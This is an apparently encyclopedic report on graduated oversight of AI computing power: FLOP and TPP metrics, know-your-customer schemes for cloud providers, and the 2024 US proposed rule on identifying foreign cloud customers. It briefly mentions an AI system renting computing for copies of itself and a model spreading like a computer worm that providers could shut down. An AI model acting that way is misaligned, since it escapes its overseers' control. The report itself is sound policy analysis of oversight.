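# Graduated oversight of AI computing power by capability, customer, scale and use

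## AI compute and the four grounds for grading its oversight

Graduated oversight of AI computing power attaches duties to the use of large amounts of computing and makes them heavier as the cause for concern grows. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon would have to give the cloud company little more than a payment card. A company that rents fifty thousand chips for three months might have to prove who owns it, tell a government what it is building, or apply for a licence. The idea relies on advanced AI needing equipment that is costly, draws a lot of electricity and leaves a trail of invoices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that governments can detect this equipment, keep people from buying it and measure its use, which is much harder with software or data.

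People also use the same equipment for much ordinary commercial and scientific work, and those who rent it have good reasons to keep their data and code private. Anyone writing such a rule therefore has to decide which cases it covers and how much someone must learn about customers to apply it.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using example data. Adjusting these numbers and later using the model both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. AI chips, or accelerators, are specialised to do many of these multiplications at once. AI compute means these chips and the data centres around them.

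Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) define the terms used below in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A node is a single computer, often with several accelerators inside. A cluster is a group of nodes networked so they can work on one job. A data centre is a building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. A workload is a job run on this hardware, such as building an AI model or simulating the weather.

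The usual yardstick for AI compute is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia has since brought out faster chips, but the H100's generation still powers some of the largest American AI data centres, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. One H100 draws up to 700 watts. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips, so a site with 10,000 H100s needs around 14 megawatts. Large sites are few enough to list, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracker covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

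### Measuring compute: FLOP and TPP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Regulators measure a model by the total FLOP used to build it, and a chip by the FLOP it can do per second. The European Union's AI Act, as Ansari recounts, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if that total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, so 10,000 of them at peak speed would need nearly twelve days to reach the threshold. Real clusters run below their peak speed and would take longer.

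US export controls score chips by a different number, total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency, BIS for short, that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the formula includes a factor of 2 to count both operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number in the multiplication.

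NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for tables with many zeros, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion. That number already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations per second and its TPP is the same, so a maker cannot change the score by quoting the speed in another format. The main category of controlled AI chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with enough performance per square millimetre.

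Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million. TPP measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, even though its larger and better memory lets it run trained models faster.

### Training, inference and who owns the chips

Training builds or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both. Heim and colleagues describe a large training run in 2024 as keeping tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy throughout, with heavy traffic between them and little to or from the internet. Inference also uses a lot of computing, because its volume grows with the number of copies of the model running and their speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,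 divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. A rule that counts only training therefore leaves out about half of a leading developer's computing.

Few organisations buy clusters of this size. Most rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies the machines and the customer decides what to run on them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself.

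OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch uses to compare chips by peak speed. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Because a separate company supplies the chips, a government can give that company duties, much as it requires banks to report suspicious payments. Google and Meta develop models on chips their own groups own, so no outsider holds the records. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply to these companies too, since otherwise a developer could escape them by classing its training as internal use.

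Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively concludes that the five leading developers with the most compute, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to smaller developers, to models for biology, robotics and video, and to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. The models behind Instagram's feed are large and use the same basic design as a chatbot. A rule based only on how many chips a company runs would treat that feed and a new frontier model alike.

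### What a compute provider knows about a customer

Providers already keep many records to bill customers, maintain machines and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out which records they keep.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
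| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing that any one job could have used | Hardly |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a job looks like large-scale training | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | The same, in finer detail | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
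| Code, data and model settings | No | What the job actually does | Does not arise |

Providers deliberately avoid looking at customers' code and data, since customers would not otherwise trust them with trade secrets or medical files. Newer chips make such access harder. The H100, for example, has a confidential computing mode that isolates a workload while it runs. Heim and colleagues think the same technology might one day let a customer prove something about a job, such as which kind of data went into training, without showing the data.

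A provider's records do not show what a customer uses computing power for. The provider can ask, but the customer can lie. Telemetry (routine readings such as power draw and memory use) gives only hints. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Each provider also sees only its own machines, so a customer who splits a large job among several providers looks small to each of them. This is called compute structuring, after the bank customers who break up deposits to avoid a report. Providers also have no records of chips that a company keeps in its own building.

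So the billing record, which is the hardest to fake, concerns scale, while the details that customers can most readily invent concern identity.

### Capability, identity, scale and use

Rules can grade oversight on four grounds, and most real rules combine two or more.

**Capability** is what a model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Grading by capability requires testing the model itself, which means access to a system that its developer may not have released. This is a deep intrusion for a handful of developers but does not affect ordinary cloud customers. Testing also comes late, because nobody can test a model until much of the computing is done. Lawmakers who want an earlier signal use the size of the training run instead, reasoning that new abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

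Grading by **identity** puts heavier duties on certain customers, such as companies whose parent is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. It depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks have long had to make such checks to prevent money laundering. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that in high-risk chip sales the seller collect the buyer's registration number, ownership structure, directors and main shareholders, and screen them against government lists. They rate this "not invasive" and moderately effective. The check works before a sale and cannot serve as continuing surveillance, and a well-built shell company may pass it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses KYC more broadly,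 to include documenting a customer's planned AI projects and logging all access and usage under the customer's name, so what the term covers varies between proposals.

Grading by **scale** requires only the number and type of chips and the hours used, which the provider already has on the bill. Heim and colleagues treat scale as a first filter that lets a provider ignore the vast majority of workloads, and it is the basis for the argument that only very large customers should be checked. Oversight becomes more intrusive when an outsider wants to see the figures. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing that a cloud company supplies to each customer as "relatively invasive". Scale is also a crude measure of danger, as Instagram's feed shows.

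**Use** is what the customer does with the machines. The least intrusive way to judge it is to compare the declared purpose with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory whose unusually high compute use could raise a red flag. They call the method non-invasive and rate its effectiveness low. Telemetry is more intrusive, and researchers have tried to use it to recognise AI training without reading customer data. Reading the code and data would settle most doubts but would be the most intrusive measure. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that monitoring content could be legally or commercially viable at the scale required, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

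The alternative to grading is uniform monitoring, which treats every workload alike. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such design. An inspector records a time stamp and a fingerprint (a hash from which nobody can practically recover the content) for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator must later show that the workloads it declared account for that traffic. If they do, the inspector can conclude that no undeclared job ran. The design has no threshold, so customers cannot avoid scrutiny by staying below one. It also does not depend on the operator's word, which matters between rival states. Ansari observes that the compute rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' self-reported figures. In a commercial cloud, though, the inspector would also record small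 customers' traffic, and the operator would have to be ready to account for their jobs.

### Eight cases

Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have proposed many arrangements that fall between graded duties and full recording. Eight cases cover the main ones. The first is a group of proposals from 2023 and 2024 for customer checks above a compute threshold, which combine scale and identity. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 relied chiefly on identity and would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 graded exports of AI chips by destination and quantity, but BIS never enforced it, and the government also withdrew a planned replacement. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a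 licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives companies from Macau or a D:5 country more than a set amount of computing.

The fifth case covers European and US laws that apply from a certain amount of training compute, using scale as a proxy for capability. The sixth uses capability itself, with a model's test results determining its security and access requirements. The last two cases concern use. One covers experiments in recognising AI training from telemetry, and the other covers proposals for international monitoring of large clusters. Some of these proposals come close to uniform recording.

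Each of the four grounds is the main basis for oversight in at least one of these cases. The cases range from a laboratory experiment to a rule in force, and two include rules that the US government dropped. The dropped rules are useful evidence about proportion because the objections of the companies and customers they would have affected are on record.

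## The 2023 and 2024 proposals for customer checks above a compute threshold

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from American cloud companies, which did not have to identify their customers. A bill in Congress in July 2023 would have banned these rentals. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for checking the largest customers instead. Their proposal was also aimed at American developers, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it comes from, and the government had little early information about who was training one.

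Microsoft had already proposed a duty to know one's cloud, customers and content in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper published that May. According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company also wanted the government to license the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them. Egan and Heim took up the duty to know customers and worked out what a provider would have to do.

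### Egan and Heim's scheme

The checks begin when a customer's computing reaches a set number of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's total at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so Egan and Heim expected anyone above the threshold to be able to afford the paperwork.

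A provider can estimate the total from its bills. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula, which they take from Heim and colleagues:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of use

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment sent to BIS that December, gives the example of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. That is 48,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds, or just under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost around $350 million.

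A provider that does not know a customer's utilisation can assume 100%, which gives the most computing the customer could have done. If that maximum is below the threshold, the customer is certainly below it. If the maximum is above the threshold, the customer may have trained one huge model, fifty small ones, or none.

Providers would usually know about a very large customer in advance, because ordering thousands of scarce chips involves talking to a sales team. For customers who increase their computing use gradually, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access.

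A count based on billed chip-hours would overstate the compute used for training because it includes inference, which Egan and Heim set aside. It also includes experiments, which they note can bring a developer's total to between two and four times the FLOP of the training itself. A rule would also need to set a counting period. If the total never reset, a company with 2,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about four years without having trained a model near that size.

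Once a customer is in scope, the provider establishes who it is. Egan and Heim drew up a list of possible requirements, based on what banks ask for:

- for the company: its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, articles of association, tax number, directors and board members
- for key staff and every beneficial owner: full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document
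- for the job: a general account of its purpose and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the machines.

A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would compare the customer's answers with government registries. It would keep records of the large requests it granted and refused, and watch for changes in usage, such as apparent training by a customer who had said it would run a finished model. A footnote adds that an AI system trying to rent computing for copies of itself would have no legal entity to present for the identity check.

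The provider must also compare each customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government and report any match. Some of the suggested criteria are existing lists, including the US sanctions list and the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Others are requests for far more computing than the leading models need and money of unclear origin. Looser criteria include a director's current affiliation with a research institution from a country of concern, and large amounts of data going to or from such a country. A start-up whose chief scientist still holds a post at a Chinese university could match, and be reported, without having broken any rule. Egan and Heim offered these as factors to consider, so the burden would depend on how officials combined them.

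In addition to reporting, Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to forbid providers to give companies on the Entity List above-threshold computing without a licence. They did not ask for export controls on other customers, including other Chinese companies. They thought it safe to monitor those customers first and restrict them later, because a provider can switch off access to rented chips at any time, whereas a government cannot recall exported chips. They feared that a complete ban would push Chinese customers to other countries' providers, and that the United States would lose both business and information.

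Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and it could move either way. It should fall if better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing, and rise if society became better at handling those abilities. The proposed threshold rose almost at once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed at the end of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for foreign customers who trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In December, Heim and Egan endorsed that figure, which is about five times the computing used to train GPT-4. They favored it because it excluded every existing model but would cover the next generation. Sastry and colleagues advised reviewing any such threshold at least once a year.

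### Four roles for compute providers

In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and colleagues, proposed a broader scheme with four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Identity checks are only part of one of these roles. The roles require very different amounts of information.

| Role | What the provider does | Data it needs | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
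| Securing | Protects models, trade secrets and personal data from theft | Little about the job itself | Against opportunistic thieves, but not against expert, state-backed hackers |
| Record keeping | Stores information on customers and their use of machines | Names, payment details, chip types and hours | Yes, providers already do it |
| Verifying identity | Establishes who the customer is and who owns it | Company papers, payment details, internet addresses | Probably, if the process is rigorous |
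| Verifying the amount and type of computing | Estimates FLOP and tells training from inference | Chip types and hours, power draw, network traffic, how busy the chips are | Probably, for the largest jobs |
| Verifying the contents of a job | Confirms, for example, which data went into training | Code and data | Not without reading them |
| Enforcing against a customer | Slows or cuts off access | Identity and evidence of a violation | Yes |
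| Enforcing against one model | Stops that model from running | Which model is running | Not without reading code or data |

Most of the useful roles rely on records that providers already have, and Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable.

They would also have the provider hold the detailed records, which the government would see after a suspected violation or through a legal demand such as a warrant. Routine reports could contain only anonymous totals. The government would not hold a file on each customer, but it would depend on a private company to decide what looks suspicious.

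The scheme's enforcement powers go furthest beyond what Egan and Heim had described. A provider could refuse to supply chips for a very large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government. It could also slow down a questionable job during an inquiry, or shut down a model that was spreading like a computer worm. A mistake could stop a legitimate company's work, so Heim and colleagues mention a process for appeals. They also point out that the United States lacked the necessary legal powers. The emergency-powers law behind the Executive Order's cloud provisions covers only foreign persons, so cutting off an American developer would require new legislation. They call their proposal a conceptual model and expect parts of it to need more work.

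All four roles depend on the provider and the customer having separate interests, which is often untrue of the largest AI developers. Some developers run their own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties with Microsoft and Amazon, so provider and customer both profited from fast progress. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme, direct inspection, and perhaps licences for the providers. These measures would burden a few very large companies and require the government to employ people who understand data centres well enough to inspect them.

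### The argument for leaving most customers out

Egan, Heim and their co-authors rely on an argument that can be set out in four lines:

1. Training a model at the frontier takes a very large number of chips.
2. Few customers use that many.
3. Every check costs money and some privacy.
4. So a government can leave most customers unchecked and still see who is training frontier models.

Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and several universities, use the same reasoning to recommend that governments exclude consumer-scale computing and chips not meant for AI from these schemes. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also recommend that governments use controls on compute only against harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and that the law limit what regulators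 may ask for. They argue that consumers lose almost no privacy if checks apply only to those who buy large amounts of AI computing directly.

The general-purpose models at the frontier in 2023 and 2024 needed large training runs and many chips, but plenty of risky work needs far less. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. It took under 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. The Executive Order addressed part of this problem by setting a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider cannot apply that threshold from its billing records alone, because it would also need to know what data the customer used.

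Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that developers increasingly make systems more capable when they run them, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In his illustration, an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in one design takes only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that does more work during inference. Large-scale inference still needs many chips, so a count of total computing would include it, and the vagueness of Egan and Heim's count is an advantage here. But the provider's records would list the company offering the model as the customer, not the people sending it requests, perhaps millions of them through automated programs. Ansari doubts that checks designed for a few large clients with long contracts can carry over to these users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests another way to find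 misuse, by looking for unusually heavy inference, for instance by someone searching software for security holes. Its discussion of cloud monitoring leaves open whether such a customer would stand out.

In 2023 Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold and a very small group to fall far above it. The threshold would be easy to apply, since hardly anyone would be near it. The world's computing capacity has grown enormously since. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in operation at the end of 2025 equalled about 16 million H100s, and OpenAI's share alone could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two days at 40% utilisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together had between 20% and 30% of the total then.

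The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the total, which would leave at least eight million H100-equivalents in other hands, enough in principle for more than 160 customers with 48,000 each. The true number of such customers must be much lower, because some of those chips run Google's and Meta's recommender systems and have no outside customer, and many others serve companies with modest needs. But the smaller AI developers could well be in the middle, where Egan and Heim expected almost nobody.

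Epoch AI also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's computing over the next few years, which would make the largest developers easier to monitor. Other companies could still cross a fixed threshold as chips became faster and cheaper, and Egan and Heim predicted that the number of companies covered by their scheme would rise. If the threshold stays fixed, the checks will gradually extend from a few developers to much of the AI industry.

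Cost is the easier problem with customer checks. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing can supply its articles of association, and it has probably given most of the same documents to its bank. Small providers may find the checks harder. Heim and colleagues worry that compliance costs will keep small providers out of the market and leave even more of it to the largest cloud companies. A high threshold helps, because small providers cannot host jobs that large.

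How much customer checks intrude on privacy depends on the data involved. Heim and colleagues observe that European data protection law protects people and puts fewer limits on information about companies. This largely settles the concern for chip-hours and power readings, but not for the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of directors and owners, which are personal data however large the company is. The critics cited in *Comprehensive AI governance* considered customer checks in the cloud incompatible with privacy rules. Checking fewer companies reduces the number of people affected, but the European directors of those companies still have the same objection.

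Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to frontier training. Egan and Heim accept that less-advanced models already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They leave these to other safeguards because setting the threshold low enough to cover those models would produce too much information to be useful. This is reasonable if those safeguards exist, but the argument does not show that unchecked customers are harmless.

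Small customers are also difficult to ignore completely, because a large customer may pose as several small ones. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this practice, called compute structuring. Their December comment to BIS went further and asked for reports every six months on below-threshold computing, totaled by region, which would reveal little about any one customer. Avellar and Grunewald's more recent proposal, meant to enforce limits on restricted customers, has providers report each customer's FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Unless such a rule sets a minimum size, the reports would cover a biology laboratory with forty chips as well as OpenAI.

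Providers could share much less by using private set intersection, which Heim and Egan suggest. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Two providers could learn that the same customer was close to the threshold at both, and learn nothing about other customers. They would have to agree on who counts as the same customer, which is hard if a shell company signed one of the contracts. American competition law might also restrict this sharing, and Egan and Heim asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance on it.

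### The banking analogy

Egan and Heim based their scheme on the rules against money laundering. Banks, like cloud companies, stand between the state and many customers, and the records they keep for their own purposes can also serve the public. American banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The compute proposals include a counterpart to nearly every one of these requirements.

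American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Evasion also rose, as customers split up their deposits to avoid the reports that banks had to file on transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim conclude from this that regulators should be willing to impose serious fines early, and that compute providers should expect customers to split their orders.

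*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and presents the checks as "a natural extension" of their "success in finance". Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but they do not say how much crime this prevented. They rightly point out that a cloud scheme could cost far less because it would cover far fewer customers, but that saving comes from departing from the banking model.

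The comparison with banks is weakest on what the intermediary can see. The law is concerned with the payment itself, and the bank knows its amount, sender and recipient. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer uses but has only the customer's word for the purpose. A bank that reports suspicious activity also suspects a crime, such as drug dealing or fraud. Training a large model is legal, so unless the customer is on a restricted list or has broken a notification rule, a provider's report would give prosecutors nothing to act on. It might still be useful to officials who want to know which companies are building frontier models, but that purpose requires less personal information.

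Checks on compute are most useful before and during a training run. A provider can stop a run halfway, much as a bank can freeze the money in an account, but once the run is complete the customer has a model file that it can copy and use on other machines, usually with far less computing than the training took.

International cooperation will probably also be harder than in banking. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and it publishes common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. Most governments want to stop organised crime, but Heim and colleagues doubt that governments will agree as readily about AI. They think some governments may attract cloud business with lighter rules, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can move to another provider or country. He rates customer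 checks as feasible in the near term, one step below the methods that providers could use today.

In one respect the analogy makes evasion look easier than it is. Splitting a training run across companies slows it down and takes a lot of engineering, whereas a criminal can split a deposit with a few more trips to the bank. Heim and colleagues calculate that if the threshold is slightly above what today's largest models use and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer hiding one run would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips.

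The most important difference is coverage. Banks identify everyone who opens an account and then examine a few more closely, so a small customer who later becomes suspicious has already been identified. A compute threshold is attractive because it spares most customers any such check. Egan and Heim, however, suggested combining the threshold with a 2021 order by President Trump, which had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign account holders in order to fight cyberattacks. The combined scheme would have light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold. As in banking, the rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would have required American providers to verify every foreign customer, however small.

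## The 2024 US rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, and the privacy objections

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 covered every foreign customer because it began as a measure against hackers, who need very little computing. The published proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes how foreign hackers rent servers from American cloud companies, use them to spy or steal data, and move to new servers before investigators can get a legal order for the records. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may never have asked for their names.

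Egan and Heim had wanted to combine their threshold with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order called for identity checks and records on foreign customers. As Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues explained in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (2021), it relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. US law lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during such an emergency.

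The Commerce Department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Many commenters supported record keeping across a wide range of services. Most worried about the cost, and some thought hackers could get past any identity check. The government's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, gave the department until September 2023 to act on the order.

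President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought AI into the policy in October 2023. It called for the reports on foreign customers' training runs and directed Commerce to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. Commerce combined both presidents' instructions in one proposal, published it on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

### What providers would have had to do

Most of the work lay in a Customer Identification Program, a written procedure that each American provider would have to draw up and follow. A provider could adapt it to its size and its customers. The draft text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, part of a database of AI laws and policies, set out the least that a provider had to obtain from a foreign customer before opening an account:

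- full legal name or, for a company, every name under which it does business
- street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the internet address from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, and the provider would need the same details about any foreign ones. Commerce defined beneficial owners as Egan and Heim had, with the same 25% cut-off. It left out the national identity numbers on their list because earlier comments had persuaded it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The visit log goes beyond anything on their list because, unlike a one-time passport check, it grows every time the customer signs in. The provider would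 have to keep the log for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

The provider then had to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, using documents, other methods or both. Its procedures had to cover when to refuse or close an account, when to watch one more closely, and what an honest customer could do after failing the check.

Most of this information would stay with the provider until law enforcement asked for it. The Commerce Department would receive a yearly certificate describing the provider's procedures and giving the number of its customers and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it could not identify. The department could also inspect the procedures and request an audit. Providers would have to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard, and would have 30 days to drop a reseller they knew had not fixed its failings. Violations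 could bring civil or criminal penalties.

Providers would have to report certain AI training deals to the government, including the customer's details, without waiting for a request. The duty would apply when a provider knew of a deal with a foreign person that could produce a large AI model capable of helping online attackers with tasks such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation. Knowledge would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by ignoring strong signs of such a deal. Commerce left the technical conditions, which might include an amount of training compute, to later notices, so companies had to comment on the duty without knowing which models it would cover.

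A provider's yearly certificate also had to describe the tools it used to detect such training. Billing records do not show what a job does, so a cautious provider might have inspected customers' work more closely than it otherwise would. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association, asked Commerce to let providers rely on the customer's own written statement. That would have protected privacy better, but customers could have lied in their statements.

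The proposal also gave the Secretary of Commerce two "special measures". One would let the Secretary ban or set conditions on accounts for customers in a country where a significant number of people were using American cloud services for attacks or reselling them to attackers. The other would allow the same restrictions on a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. The Secretary had to consult other departments and publish the grounds, and the measure would take effect 30 days later. The Secretary also had to consider the harm to legitimate business, since a measure against a whole country would cut off its law-abiding customers. Another factor was whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States, which gives investigators another way to obtain evidence.

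Providers could avoid the identity checks by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse. They would have to list "red flags", such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, then look for them and respond. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry consortium that shared threat data using methods that protect privacy. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have to file the reports on AI training.

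This exemption let providers monitor what customers do instead of checking who they are. A provider with good detection tools could leave most customers alone and still catch an attacker with flawless identity documents. But it would have to watch accounts for unusual behaviour, which some customers may like less than showing a passport. Larger companies would find it easier to qualify because they already have security teams.

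### Free trials, proxies and domain names

The checks had no minimum scale, and the definition of covered services included free and trial offers. A student in Nairobi trying out a server for a weekend would have to supply the same basic details as a foreign company renting 48,000 H100s.

Commerce also sorted customers by identity into only two groups, US persons and everyone else. A Danish hospital and a company based in a D:5 country faced the same basic checks unless the provider's risk assessment or a special measure led to different treatment.

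A threshold like Egan and Heim's would have defeated the rule's original purpose of stopping hackers. A hacker needs only a cheap server for a few days, so a rule that exempted small customers would miss most hackers, while a rule aimed at frontier training can exempt small customers such as students. Commerce had combined two problems that call for very different minimum scales, and it designed the identity checks for hacking.

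The range of services was wide as well. The draft text covered products that provide computing resources and let the customer run software that is "not predefined". In its commentary, Commerce stated that this would capture three services that have nothing to do with training AI:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to readers so that pages load faster
- proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic so that the site sees the proxy's address
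- domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use.

Commerce excluded domain name registration because registrars provide no computing resources. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that customers of the three included services cannot run their own software either, so the commentary contradicted the draft text. If storing and sending a user's code were enough, it argued, the rule would also cover email and cloud storage. The coalition also pointed out that many registrars resell other companies' services, so the rule might cover them anyway.

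Some commenters had wanted a broad definition. For example, the coalition cites a 2022 filing in which the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, argued that web hosting and domain registration already qualified. Commerce could have met much of the coalition's objection by keeping the draft text and dropping the three examples.

A wider definition affects more small companies. Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, about 99% of which have 500 employees or fewer, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The range is too wide to be much help in judging how the burden would fall.

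According to the coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, Commerce estimated that one customer review would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A customer who pays $5 a month would take almost eight months to bring in that much revenue. The coalition compared this estimate with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on a review. The bank figures probably overstate the cost for a hosting company, which could design a simpler check, but even the official estimate is high relative to the price of cheap services. For a customer spending $350 million on a training run, a $4,500 review would add about a thousandth of one percent to the cost.

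### Why American customers would have had to answer too

Executive Order 13984 concerns foreigners, and Commerce did not propose that providers fully verify Americans' identities. But a provider cannot know which applicants are foreign until it has asked all of them. The draft rule required providers to have procedures for finding out whether each potential customer and beneficial owner was a US person, and to exercise reasonable diligence when someone claimed to be one.

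In its commentary, Commerce expected providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from every applicant, but the rule's text required the full list only from foreign applicants. The difference would probably have mattered little, because a company that faces penalties for mistaking a foreigner for an American has good reason to ask everyone for more information.

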